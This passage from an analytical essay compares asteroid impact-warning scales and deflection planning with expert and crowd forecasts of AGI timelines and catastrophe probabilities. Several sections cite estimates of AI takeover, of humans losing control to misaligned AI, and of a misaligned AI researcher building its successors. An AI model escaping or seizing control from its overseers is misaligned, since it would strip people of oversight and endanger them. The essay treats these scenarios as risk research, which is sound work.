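An asteroid must meet every threshold in a row of the table, so a high probability cannot make up for a small size or a distant date. The thresholds also reflect what each response involves. Planning an evacuation requires a fairly narrow idea of where the asteroid would land, which astronomers are unlikely to have until the probability is high. A space mission works best with decades of notice, so planning for one starts at a tenth of the probability required for evacuation planning and up to 30 years earlier. Mission planning is also limited to larger asteroids, because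 nobody would send a spacecraft to deflect one 10 to 20 metres across.

The Palermo scale can't make this distinction. A 15-metre asteroid with a 2% chance of hitting in a year's time and a 60-metre asteroid with a 3% chance of hitting in 40 years would both score about −0.8, if both were as dense and as fast as NASA assumed 2024 YR4 to be. Under the agreed rules, the first calls only for a warning, while the second also calls for work on a mission.

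SMPAG describes the 1% level as a compromise "between not being overly alarmist and not warning too late". It chose the 20-metre limit because the asteroid that exploded over Chelyabinsk, about 18 metres across, did a surprising amount of damage. Both thresholds depend as much on judgments about what people can absorb as on calculations of risk, and the exact cut-offs are somewhat arbitrary. NASA's estimate of the chance that 2024 YR4 would hit Earth rose from 0.91% to 1.2% between 24 and 27 January 2025, and that modest change was enough to trigger an official notification.

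With a 1.3% chance of impact, 2024 YR4 met the conditions for a warning and for mission planning. IAWN addressed its notice to SMPAG's chair and to the United Nations Office for Outer Space Affairs. The probability never came near the 10% that would have triggered preparations on the ground. Meeting the mission-planning threshold only starts a study of the options and doesn't commit anyone to building anything.

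### Why an early push can be small

A spacecraft can make an asteroid miss the Earth by changing the asteroid's speed slightly, so that it reaches the point where the two orbits cross before or after the Earth does.

The effect builds up with every orbit. Suppose a spacecraft changes the speed v of an asteroid on a roughly circular orbit by a small amount Δv, along its direction of travel. The size of the orbit changes by a fraction 2Δv/v. By Kepler's third law, the time the asteroid takes to go round the Sun changes by one and a half times that fraction, or 3Δv/v. After a time t, the asteroid is therefore about 3 × Δv × t away from where it would have been. To turn a direct hit into a miss, this distance must be at least about the radius of the Earth, R:

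Δv ≈ R / (3t)

Thomas Ahrens and Alan Harris published this rule in *Nature* in 1992 as about 7 centimetres per second divided by the lead time in years. The last column of the table below compares the result with 2.7 millimetres per second, the largest push anyone has measured on an asteroid.

| Time between push and impact | Speed change needed | Multiple of the largest measured push |
|---|---|---|
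| 1 year | 6.7 cm per second | 25 |
| 10 years | 0.67 cm per second | 2.5 |
| 20 years | 0.34 cm per second | 1.2 |

The one-year figure is optimistic for many asteroids. The factor of three applies only after about a full orbit, and 2024 YR4 takes four years to orbit the Sun. Over a small part of an orbit, the displacement is closer to Δv × t, which would raise the required velocity change to about 20 centimetres per second. Real missions would also aim for more than a bare miss, because Earth's gravity widens the target and planners would want a safety margin.

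An asteroid's size matters even more than lead time. An asteroid twice as wide has about eight times the mass, so it needs eight times the momentum for the same change of speed. Doubling the diameter therefore increases the momentum needed by as much as cutting the lead time from 16 years to two.

The push needed to deflect an asteroid can jump suddenly instead of rising smoothly as the impact date approaches. If Apophis had been heading for the keyhole that would have led to an impact in 2036, a spacecraft arriving ten years before the 2029 flyby would have needed to shift it by only about a kilometre, which takes a push of around a thousandth of a millimetre per second. After the flyby, with seven years left, a spacecraft would have had to shift it by the radius of the Earth, which takes about a centimetre per second, roughly nine thousand times as much. A planner who knew only the number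 of years left before 2036 would have missed the most important deadline, the 2029 flyby.

### DART, and the years a mission uses up

NASA has tried to move an asteroid once. Its DART spacecraft, which weighed about 580 kg, hit Dimorphos at about 6.1 km per second on 26 September 2022. Dimorphos is roughly 150 metres across and orbits a larger asteroid, which made the effect of the collision easy to time from Earth. Each orbit took 11 hours and 55 minutes before the collision. Thomas and colleagues reported in *Nature* in 2023 that the collision had shortened this by 33 minutes.

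In the same journal, Cheng and colleagues calculated that Dimorphos had slowed by 2.7 millimetres per second. Much of the push came from rock that the collision threw backwards, like exhaust from a rocket. The total push was about 3.6 times what the spacecraft's momentum alone would have supplied, though it could be from 2.2 to 4.9 times, depending on Dimorphos's density. The same change of speed in an asteroid orbiting the Sun would take about 25 years to shift it by the radius of the Earth. Several such spacecraft, or a heavier one, could shift it that far sooner. The extra push that debris would give another asteroid remains uncertain, because one collision can't show how much this push varies with the type of rock.

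NASA approved DART for preliminary design in June 2017, after years of earlier studies, and launched it in November 2021. The spacecraft hit its target asteroid ten months later, more than five years after that approval. An asteroid gets no push during that time, so the lead time in the formula is the warning time left after building and flying the spacecraft.

Suppose a deflection mission takes five years to prepare and reach the asteroid. If a government starts ten years before the impact, the push has five years to work and must change the asteroid's velocity by 1.3 centimetres per second. If the government waits three years before starting, the push has only two years to work and the required change is 3.4 centimetres per second. The delay uses up 30% of the warning but makes the required push two and a half times as large. If the government waits five years, the mission arrives on the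 day of the impact. Similarly, in the three-date AGI example, work that took five years to help anybody had no value if AGI arrived in two, because the help would come too late.

A crash programme could be faster. Briefing slides that NASA prepared for a 2024 exercise describe about three years as an aggressive schedule by historical standards. In 2025, *Space Mission Options for Reconnaissance and Mitigation of Asteroid 2024 YR4* examined missions to the asteroid in case the Moon needed protecting. The best reconnaissance launches were in late 2028, which left roughly three years to prepare. The study judged deflection impractical and looked at breaking the asteroid up instead.

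### What officials did in exercises

No tracked asteroid has yet needed deflecting. Waiting looks wise in the cases of Apophis and 2024 YR4 partly because both were going to miss Earth, and neither alert lasted long enough for a government to choose between paying for a mission and waiting for better data. Evidence about that choice comes from exercises in which officials respond to a fictional asteroid threat without spending real money.

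In April 2024, NASA and the US Federal Emergency Management Agency held an asteroid impact exercise at the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory in Maryland, with nearly 100 participants from American and foreign agencies. In the scenario, an asteroid had a 72% chance of hitting the Earth on 12 July 2038, a little over 14 years away. It could be anywhere from 60 to 800 metres across, a more than two-thousandfold range in mass. Telescopes could not observe it again for seven months because it was about to pass behind the Sun.

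The participants could wait for those observations, start work on a spacecraft to fly past the asteroid, or start on a more capable one that would stay beside it. According to the organisers' summary, many wanted as much information as possible, as soon as possible, but doubted that anyone would pay for it before the risk was more certain. One said, "Congress will tell us to wait". The asteroid was far past every SMPAG threshold, so the hesitation was not about whether the danger was high enough to count.

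Waiting seven months was defensible. If a mission took about as long as DART, the delay would have raised the required push by only about 7%, and the new observations might have ruled out an impact. The organisers worried more about the years after that, because they doubted that a programme could survive 14 years of budget cycles, elections and staff changes.

Launching later would have required more spacecraft for two of the methods in the exercise. The exercise handout, NASA's *Space Mission Options*, lists spacecraft that would crash into the asteroid as DART did. With a launch in July 2032, planners would have needed one or two of them in the easier of two cases and seven in the harder one. With a launch in August 2034, they would have needed two in the easier case and 12 in the harder one. The later group would have arrived two and a half years before the impact instead of five, so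 the formula would predict about twice as many. Pushing the asteroid slowly with exhaust from a spacecraft's engines would have taken 11 spacecraft in the easier case with a launch in 2029 and more than 20 with a launch in 2033. A single nuclear device would have been enough at either date.

Waiting could also lower the cost of flying past the asteroid to inspect it. NASA put the earliest launch, in November 2025, about a year and a half after the exercise, in the most expensive of three cost bands. A launch in September 2027 was in the cheapest band and would have reached the asteroid only a year later than the first. The last option, a launch in August 2034, was also in the cheapest band, but it would have arrived in January 2036, the same month as the last group of impactors and too late for its findings to help design them.

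An earlier exercise suggests that even a prompt start may leave little time to spare. The scenario for a 2023 planetary defence conference had an asteroid due to hit Earth in 2036. NASA (2023) described a nuclear mission that could launch in October 2027, reach the asteroid in January 2030 and begin its detonations that August, more than seven years after the conference.

Disagreement can also use up lead time. A 2019 exercise gave participants eight years' warning of an asteroid impact in 2027. They decided to send six spacecraft to crash into the asteroid, and also considered nuclear devices. By September 2024 in the fictional timeline, according to *2019 PDC Mitigation Mission Options* (Barbee, Chodas and colleagues, 2019), one spacecraft had failed at launch, two had broken down on the way, and the three that hit the asteroid had accidentally broken off a piece. The nuclear devices had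 not been launched, because the controversy over using them "was not resolved in time". The main body was now going to miss the Earth, but the fragment was still heading for it, and no working spacecraft remained near the fragment.

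## What forecasts and surveys say about AGI's date and danger

Astronomers can calculate an impact probability from a measured orbit, but p(t) and q(t) have to come from people's judgement, because nobody can measure when AGI will arrive or how dangerous it will be. One group of forecasters expects AI to surpass the best human AI researchers in 2027, while the median expert on a large panel puts AGI in 2050. Estimates of the chance of catastrophe run from well under 1% to more than a third.

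### Current forecasts of the date

The earliest dates come from a small research group that published *AI 2027*, a scenario of very fast AI progress, in April 2025. The group's *Q3.5 Timelines Update* of 10 November 2026 (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecasts that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive during 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. A company has a superhuman AI researcher when it would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. The update also gives a 35–65% chance that AI better than top human experts at virtually all tasks will arrive before 2028. That level of ability is slightly higher than AGI.

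Their main evidence was an estimate by METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as it had historically and that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues took this to mean that AI alone was speeding progress up 1.7 times. Simple extrapolations gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028. Their own computer model gave a median of February 2027 when they kept only the runs that matched the 1.7 figure. The methods agree fairly well, but several start from the same estimate about one company, and METR would not have been surprised by an overall speed-up anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times.

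The 2050 date comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). The institute runs LEAP, a panel of AI scientists, industry leaders, economists, policy researchers and "superforecasters" (people with unusually good records of predicting world events). Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, it asked how likely it was that more than half of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI existed and, if so, when. AGI here meant a commercially available system that outperformed a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system could cost at most five times as much as equivalent human labour.

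The median expert gave AGI an 80% chance before 2100. Assuming it came, the median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters gave a median of 2047. These dates leave out the 20% chance that AGI does not arrive this century. Including it gives roughly a 20% chance by 2039 and 40% by 2050, and the chance does not reach 50% until the late 2050s. (This is approximate, because it multiplies the medians of separate answers.)

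Toby Ord's estimate lies in between. In an interview recorded in July 2026, he kept the median of 2038 from his essay on broad timelines but said he could not rule out arrival within nine months.

On Metaculus, a forecasting website open to anyone, about 1,800 people have predicted when the first general AI system will be "devised, tested, and publicly announced". Their median forecast was August 2032 in a copy of the page that Longterm Wiki saved in about March 2026.

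| Forecast | Milestone | Chance of arrival |
|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | AI researchers preferable to the best humans | Over 50% by the end of 2027 |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% by the end of 2027 |
| Metaculus, about March 2026 | General AI system publicly announced | 50% by August 2032 |
| Ord, July 2026 | AI that could take over the world and is doubling the rate of scientific progress | 10% within about 3 years, 50% by 2038, 90% only after about 100 years |
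| Forecasting Research Institute, median expert, spring 2026 | Affordable commercial AI that outperforms strong professionals | 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050, 60% by 2065, 80% by 2100 |

A typical panel member's forecast understates how uncertain the panel is as a whole. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found that about half of the variation in experts' forecasts came from each expert's own uncertainty and half from disagreement between experts. If the same split holds for AGI dates, the panel's combined distribution would have about twice the variance of a typical member's, and so about 1.4 times the standard deviation.

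### Definitions explain only part of the gap

Some of these milestones could arrive years apart even if everyone agreed about the technology. A company might use a superhuman AI researcher internally long before it sold anything that met the LEAP definition, and the panel would then have to agree that the product qualified. Questions about what a panel will agree on are also easy to misread. The institute revised its *Introducing LEAP* after critics found that it had misinterpreted an earlier question of this type.

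Wording can change a forecast by decades even when two questions describe nearly the same event. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* collected answers from 2,778 researchers in October 2023. Their combined forecast gave a 50% chance by 2047 that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. When the question asked about every occupation instead, the forecast did not reach 50% until 2116. An occupation consists of tasks, so the dates should be close together, but they are 69 years apart.

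Forecasts also depend on who makes them. In February 2026, organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for leaders in work on existential risk, surveyed people due to attend. They defined AGI as AI that could fully automate more than 90% of the jobs in the 2025 economy, including manual ones. This definition is harder to meet than LEAP's in one respect, because LEAP's leaves out physical work. Yet the median date for a 50% chance of AGI was 2033 among the 59 attendees who agreed to share their answers.

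One attendee thought limiting the question to computer jobs would bring the date forward by one to three years. LEAP's conditions about price, commercial release and panel agreement make its date later, but they would have to add well over a decade to explain the gap. The gap is more likely due to who answered. People who think AGI is far away have less reason to make a career of working on its dangers, and critics of the summit survey complained that organisers had invited people partly for sharing a particular set of views.

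Some predictions of AGI don't define it. In the *State of AI Report 2026*, an annual review by the investor Nathan Benaich, the final prediction for the coming year is simply "AGI 2027". Benaich grades his predictions every year, and counted two of the previous ten as correct, five as partly correct and three as wrong. Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, points out that nobody can grade the AGI prediction without first deciding what it means.

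### How the forecasts have moved

In October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, the median Metaculus forecast for AGI was 2040. By about March 2026, it was August 2032. Over those roughly three and a half years, the expected wait fell from nearly 18 years to about six and a half, or by an average of more than three years per year.

Forecasts moved even faster on a Metaculus question with an easier definition of AGI. The definition requires a single system that can do things like solve the maths section of the SAT, an American college entrance exam, from a picture and explore all 24 rooms of the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*. The Decoder reported that the median forecast had moved from October 2042 to January 2026 in about a year.

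Individual forecasters have moved their AGI dates both earlier and later. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023–2026* (2026) tracks forecasters who regularly update theirs. In 2023 and 2024, they generally moved their dates earlier. In 2025, only Benjamin Todd did so, while others moved theirs later. Everyone who changed their date between January and April 2026 moved it earlier. FutureSearch (2026), which also describes this comparison, admits that fitting some of these forecasters to a common definition of AGI is "a bit of a stretch".

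Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, changed his forecasts several times in 2026. At the start of the year, his median date for AI that could replace a company's software engineers was late 2029. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved it to mid-2028. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) gave slightly earlier dates for the group, with somewhat more confidence. At that point, Kokotajlo gave a 50% chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029. Less than three months later, he and all his co-authors expected one in 2027. Even his August forecast, the most aggressive in the group, had given less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress as much as it was by November.

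The median forecast date for AGI will move even if nobody has made a mistake. If AGI has a constant 10% chance of arriving each year, for example, the median wait is always about 6.6 years, so the median date moves one year later for every year without AGI. An asteroid's possible impact date doesn't slip this way. The Metaculus median moved earlier despite this drift, which suggests that either the new evidence was very strong or forecasters had started out much too cautious.

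Astronomers already know the physics of orbits, so better measurements usually settle whether an asteroid will hit Earth, as they did for 2024 YR4. New evidence about AI can instead show that the forecasting model itself is wrong. After November's surprise, Lifland and colleagues considered several explanations for their model's failure but could not decide which was right.

In January 2026, Kokotajlo's 80% interval for the arrival of superintelligence ran from 2027 to 2195, and Eli Lifland's ran from 2028 to 2165. Their later revisions fall well within those ranges. A planner who had used the whole distribution would have been less surprised by the revisions than one who had used only the median.

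Experts and superforecasters have moved closer together on at least one broader question. In the spring of 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute again asked its panel to rate AI's effect on society by 2040 on a ten-level scale of technological importance. Among people who had also answered nine months earlier, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, which more than halved the gap.

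### The track record so far

Nobody can yet check who was right about AGI, but the dates of many shorter-term predictions have passed. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the public expected much slower progress than occurred. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less, while AI company leaders slightly overestimated it.

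The largest forecasting errors were in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of over 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate was that AI would solve an open problem of the kind that carries a Millennium Prize in about 2054. In September 2026, OpenAI published an AI solution to one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem about fluid flow. Murphy and colleagues report that the median LEAP expert had given a 60% chance that AI would solve one, or substantially help to, by 2040. Todd had put the chance at 7% by December 2027. He had also forecast a score of 32% on FrontierMath, a test of difficult mathematics, by the end of 2026. Most people guessed lower, but the best score had reached 94% by September.

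Even forecasts for the same year went out of date quickly. METR measures how long a software task AI can complete with 80% reliability, in hours of human work. LEAP experts surveyed in spring 2026 expected this to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. Anthropic's Mythos model reached 3.1 hours before the survey closed.

Todd notes, however, that most forecasters correctly expected AI to have little effect on GDP and employment by now. The boldest forecasters have overestimated the pace of progress. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that the quantities they had forecast were changing at about 65% of the predicted pace, and later raised this estimate to about 75%. According to Longterm Wiki's *Clarifying How Our AI Timelines Forecasts Have Changed Since AI 2027*, the AI 2027 group had never been confident that AGI would arrive in 2027, contrary to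 press reports.

This record is a good reason to distrust the slowest forecasts, but it does not show how much earlier their dates should be. The forecasters' worst misses were on tests with answers that are easy to check. The LEAP definition requires AI to do most of the work in every non-physical occupation, and a model can improve greatly at mathematics and still fail at parts of ordinary jobs.

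### Estimates of catastrophe

The largest set of estimates comes from the 2023 survey by AI Impacts. One group of researchers gave a median probability of 5% that future AI advances would cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". Another group gave a median of 10% that this would happen because humans were unable to control AI. The second event is only one way for the first to happen, so it can't be more likely. The second group's estimate may have been higher because the mention of loss of control brought a vivid danger to mind.

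The survey also asked people to assume that AI would one day outperform humans at every task, and to divide 100% probability among outcomes from extremely good to extremely bad. The median for extremely bad outcomes, such as human extinction, was again 5%. Depending on the question, between 38% and 51% of researchers gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction. Still, 68% of respondents thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones.

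Superforecasters have given much lower figures. In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, their median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 0.38%, compared with 3% among AI specialists.

Attendees of the 2026 summit gave far higher estimates, with a median of 25% and a mean of 34%. But their question covered extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 from any cause, including wars and pandemics as well as AI.

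| Who answered | Event | Assumes AGI arrives? | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023 | Extremely bad outcome, such as extinction, from AI that outperforms humans at every task | Yes | 5% |
| AI researchers, 2023 | AI causes extinction or permanent, severe disempowerment | No | 5% |
| AI researchers, 2023 | The same, because humans cannot control AI | No | 10% |
| AI specialists, 2022 | AI causes extinction by 2100 | No | 3% |
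| Superforecasters, 2022 | AI causes extinction by 2100 | No | 0.38% |
| Summit attendees, 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment by 2100, from any cause | No | 25% |

Only the first row is an estimate of something like q(t), and it gives a single figure for all arrival dates. The other rows are overall probabilities, which already include the chance that AGI never arrives or arrives after the deadline. If AGI has an 80% chance of arriving by 2100 and a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe when it does, the overall risk by 2100 is 4%, ignoring catastrophes that come later. Using that 4% as q(t) and multiplying by 80% again would give 3.2%. The same mistake would make the risk ten times too small for somebody who gave AGI only a 10% chance of arriving.

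Humans could also lose control to AI without going extinct. The AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris gave about a 35% chance of an AI takeover within ten years. He mostly agreed with Ryan Greenblatt, another safety researcher, who thinks a takeover would have about a 25% chance of leading to human extinction over the following 300 years. Multiplying the two gives about a 9% chance of extinction from such a takeover. Treating takeover and extinction as the same event would make the estimate about four times as high.

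Neel Nanda, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, put the chance that AI leads to human extinction at 10% or more, according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*. He called this "ridiculously high". His estimate has no stated deadline.

### Do forecasters expect early AGI to be more dangerous?

Many people who expect AGI soon are also alarmed about it. Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse* (2026) reports that Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and wrote that people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". The alignment researcher Paul Christiano then said he saw a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control "in the very near term", according to Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*. Lifland and colleagues give a reason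 to link early arrival with danger, arguing that companies are not on track to align a superhuman AI researcher and that using a misaligned one to build its successors would be extremely dangerous. If such a system arrives in 2027, there is little time to change course.

These warnings do not show that q(t) is higher for early dates, because anyone who thinks AGI is near will expect more risk this decade, even if they think it would be just as dangerous in 2045.

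The summit survey comes closer to testing the link, because everyone had the same deadline of 2100 and nobody's median date for AGI was later than 2045. Attendees who expected AGI sooner tended to give higher estimates of existential risk, but the correlation was only −0.25, so differences in expected dates account for about 6% of the variation in risk estimates. With 59 people, the 95% confidence interval for the correlation runs from about −0.48 to just above zero.

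The attendees' priorities differed more clearly. Those who expected AGI by 2032 leaned towards spending more on the risk of takeover by misaligned AI, and those who expected it later leaned towards less. This may reflect their views on urgency as much as on danger.

A correlation across respondents also can't show how any one person's estimate of danger depends on the date. Someone might expect AGI early and think it very dangerous because they are impressed by AI in general, yet believe that a ten-year delay wouldn't change the danger. To estimate q(t), a survey would have to ask each respondent how dangerous AGI would be if it arrived in different years, such as 2028, 2035 and 2050, and none of these surveys did.

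The answer could greatly change how much of the total risk comes from an early date. In the earlier three-date example, the chance of catastrophe was 5% at every date, and the two-year case accounted for a fifth of the total risk. If the chance were instead 10% in the two-year case, 5% in the ten-year case and 2% in the thirty-year case, the total would fall only slightly, to 4.8%, but the two-year case would account for 42% of it.

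### Are the numbers firm enough to rank by?

A planner who refuses to use these forecasts still has to make assumptions. For example, funding only projects that take ten years to produce results makes sense only if AGI is unlikely to arrive sooner. Written forecasts expose such assumptions to criticism, and people can check short-term forecasts against what happens. Katja Grace, who has led the AI Impacts surveys since 2016, argues in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that misunderstandings about their methods have made the surveys seem less reliable than they are.

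The date forecasts also agree that the chance of AGI by 2039 is at least about 20%. The median LEAP expert, whose forecast is the slowest in the first table, implies about that figure, Ord gives about 50%, and Lifland and colleagues would presumably go much higher. Since no probability can exceed 100%, the highest of these figures is at most about five times the lowest. But one reply to *I don't think the probability of AGI this year is above 10%* (2026) put the chance of AGI before the end of 2035 at much less than 1 in 10,000.

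The catastrophe estimates are much less reliable. Among specialists and superforecasters in the 2022 tournament, the middle 90% of estimates for extinction by AI ran from about one in a million to 37%, even excluding seven people who answered exactly zero. The top of that range is about 400,000 times the bottom, which would move a score on a logarithmic scale like Palermo by 5.6 units. Astronomers worried that their impact probabilities might be wrong by a factor of ten, or one unit. They can also check their methods against hundreds of asteroids whose impacts were ruled out by later observations, whereas nobody can build a track record at predicting human extinction.

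The forecasts therefore show that AGI within 15 years is a serious possibility. But they are too uncertain for a planner to rank AI among other threats, because its rank would depend mostly on whose estimate of the probability of catastrophe the planner chose.

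## What an asteroid-style score for AI would say

Forecasters disagree about the chance of an AI catastrophe, but researchers have proposed scales that cover it. Two proposals borrow from the Torino scale, one for global catastrophes in general and one for AI. Neither uses the Palermo formula, which gives AI a score well above or somewhat below the asteroid record, depending on what counts as the background risk.

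### A colour code for global catastrophes

*Global Catastrophic and Existential Risks Communication Scale* (Turchin and Denkenberger, 2017) sorts threats to humanity into six colours and matches each colour to a level of preventive action from a list by Tonn and Stiefel.

| Colour | Chance of human extinction in the next 100 years | Example | Level of action |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | Under 0.00001% | The Sun becomes a red giant | Do nothing |
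| Green | 0.00001–0.001% | Asteroid like the one linked to the dinosaurs' extinction | Minor tax incentives and programmes |
| Yellow | 0.001–0.1% | Eruption of a supervolcano | Major programmes, such as a carbon tax |
| Orange | 0.1–10% | Full-scale nuclear war | Projects on the scale of the Manhattan Project |
| Red | 10–100% | Failure to control AI | Rationing, population control and strict regulation |
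| Purple | Imminent | A world war about to begin | An economy on an extreme war footing |

A colour covers a whole class of events, such as impacts by any asteroid, known or unknown, while the Torino scale rates one asteroid at a time.

Most of the bands span a factor of 100, because experts on these threats can rarely give more than an order-of-magnitude estimate. Turchin and Denkenberger argue that prevention seldom needs more precision, since an asteroid with a 5% chance of hitting would need nearly the same response as one with a 25% chance. For a 60-metre asteroid ten years away, however, either probability would trigger work on a mission under the space agencies' thresholds, but only the higher one would trigger preparations on the ground.

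Wide bands do hide some disagreement. In the 2022 forecasting tournament, the median estimates of extinction by AI fall in the orange band for both superforecasters and AI specialists, but the middle 90% of individual estimates ran from green to red. Turchin and Denkenberger rated AI red, although their chart gave misaligned AI a 1–10% chance over the century, which is orange on probability alone. They presumably rated it higher because they treated it as a threat to all life on Earth.

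The basic colour ignores the date within the century, so a 5% chance of extinction is orange whether the danger comes in 2030 or 2110. But Turchin and Denkenberger allow a threat to move up one colour if it needs action within about five years, and they reserve purple for catastrophes that have started or could start at any moment. They count the years until people must act to prevent the catastrophe, not the years until it happens. Extreme global warming, for example, might come only at the end of the century, but cutting emissions now would reduce it. This comes closer to measuring urgency than the Palermo formula, which would give a distant threat a low score even if the only chance to prevent it were this year.

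The adjustment is very coarse, though. Moving up a colour can correspond to a hundredfold increase in probability, while bringing a threat forward from 30 years to five raises R, the Palermo scale's normalised risk, only sixfold. The paper's 2017 estimate put AGI two to three decades away. A planner who now believes alignment work must happen within five years could move AI from red to purple, which would mean calling for a war economy.

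The scale helps least when nobody knows the probability. In a post announcing the paper, Turchin and Denkenberger suggest that the colour can then stand for the amount of prevention required, which they consider known for AI. But for a funder who wants to find out how much prevention AI requires, the colour would only restate somebody else's answer. The paper leaves how neglected and how solvable each problem is to future work. It also suggests a scale for interventions instead of risks, which would be closer to what a funder needs.

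### A Torino scale for AI

Tommaso Dorigo, a particle physicist, proposed his version in a post on Science 2.0, a science blogging site, soon after signing an open letter calling for a moratorium on AI development. He listed seven threats, from disruption of the stock market to a misaligned superintelligence. He placed each in one of five likelihood bands and one of three severity bands, then combined the two into a threat index that goes up to 10.

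Dorigo rated each threat separately for the short, medium and long term, with divisions at roughly 10 and 30 years. He thought AI was almost certain to damage trust in news in the short term, but that countermeasures would probably spread later. He expected the likelihood of harm from AI-powered weapons to rise from low to medium to high across the three periods. A single score that averaged the periods could make these two threats look alike.

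Likelihood hardly affects the index for existential threats. Such a threat scores 10 if its probability is above 1 in 10,000 and 9 if it is lower. The median forecasts of both tournament groups would score 10, and so would a forecast of 90%. If new evidence cut the chance of catastrophe from 50% to 0.02%, the index would stay at 10. This fits poorly with Dorigo's aim of directing attention to the threats with the largest product of likelihood and severity.

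Dorigo calls his likelihoods arbitrary and warns that the values "cannot be the basis of motivated decisions" such as allocating resources. He points out that the Torino scale has a precise purpose, to identify which asteroids astronomers should monitor more carefully, and that the use of an AI version is less clear. He mainly hoped that arguing over the numbers would make people think harder about the threats.

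Dorigo and scientists from other fields later published a version with ten threats, but neither his scale nor the colour code appears to have come into regular use. More recent schemes classify AI risks differently. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports how 272 experts rated the severity of AI risks from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic). Dangerous capabilities, competitive dynamics, and weapons and cyberattacks received some of the highest ratings. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Action Summit Tool AI Explainer V5* (2025) sorts AI systems into tiers by their autonomy, generality and intelligence, which a regulator could do without forecasting anything, and uses the tiers to set requirements for training and deployment.

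### The Palermo formula applied to AI

The Palermo formula uses a probability P, a number of years ΔT and a background frequency fB. Suppose AI has a 5% chance of causing human extinction ten years from now. The 5% matches the AI researchers' median for outcomes this bad. Here it is the whole probability of a catastrophe on that date, p(t) × q(t), so if q(t) is also 5%, AGI would have to be certain to arrive then.

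The best-supported background rate is the rate of human extinction from natural causes. *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall, 2019) estimates how high it could be. Nobody can measure this rate directly, because humans have never gone extinct, but a high rate would make humanity's survival so far very unlikely. If the yearly rate is a constant μ, the chance of surviving t years is e^(−μt).

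*Homo sapiens* has existed for at least 200,000 years. At a rate of 1 in 87,000 a year, the chance of lasting that long would be about 10%. At 1 in 14,000, it would be about one in a million. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues conclude that the true rate is probably below the first figure and almost certainly below the second. With the first as the background,

R = 0.05 / (10 × 1/87,000) ≈ 435

score = log10 435 ≈ +2.6

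The catastrophe would be 435 times as likely as natural extinction over the same decade. This ratio, R, is about 35 times that of Apophis at its record score of +1.10. Because 1 in 87,000 is an upper limit, the true score against natural extinction would probably be higher.

This calculation may be biased, because only a species that has survived can do it and a long record might reflect luck. In the simplest model by Snyder-Beattie and colleagues, this bias loosens the limit to at most about 1 in 53,000, which would lower the AI score by 0.2. They argue that the bias could be much larger only if early humans had almost no chance of developing science quickly, which they find implausible. In *Extinction of the human species*, ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins (2025) also report an objection from the risk researcher Seth Baum that modern civilisation may be fragile in ways that earlier humans were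 not, so early humans' survival may not show how well people today would cope with the same natural disasters.

### The missing background frequency

*The Palermo Technical Impact Hazard Scale* describes the background as "the usual state of affairs or status quo". Craters on the Moon provide a very long record of the background for asteroids. Nuclear weapons and engineered viruses have no such record, and natural extinction rates do not include the risks from them.

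Man-made risks could easily be larger than natural ones. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues give the example of the Cuban missile crisis, when President Kennedy put the odds of nuclear war at between one in three and even. If only one nuclear war in a thousand would cause human extinction, the risk that year was at least 1 in 3,000, more than four times their most cautious limit on the risk from natural causes.

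If the background risk, including man-made risks, is 1 in 1,000 a year, R falls to 0.05 / (10 × 0.001) = 5 and the score falls to +0.7. This is below the peak score for Apophis, even though the danger from AI is unchanged.

ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins write that researchers studying unprecedented threats have to "fumble in the dark" with what they have. They cite Toby Ord's estimate of a 1 in 6 chance of existential catastrophe over a century, including a 1 in 10 chance from AI. Subtracting the AI risk from the total leaves about 1 in 15 for everything else. Spread evenly over the century, these figures give background risks of about 1 in 600 a year with AI and 1 in 1,500 without it.

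| Background for a 5% catastrophe in 10 years | Yearly frequency | R | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural extinction, from the 2-million-year survival of the genus *Homo* | Under 1 in 870,000 | Over 4,350 | Over +3.6 |
| Natural extinction, from the 200,000-year survival of *Homo sapiens* | Under 1 in 87,000 | Over 435 | Over +2.6 |
| Natural extinction, near-certain limit | Under 1 in 14,000 | Over 70 | Over +1.8 |
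| Ord's estimate of existential risk, without AI | 1 in 1,500 | 7.5 | +0.9 |
| Illustrative figure including man-made risks | 1 in 1,000 | 5 | +0.7 |
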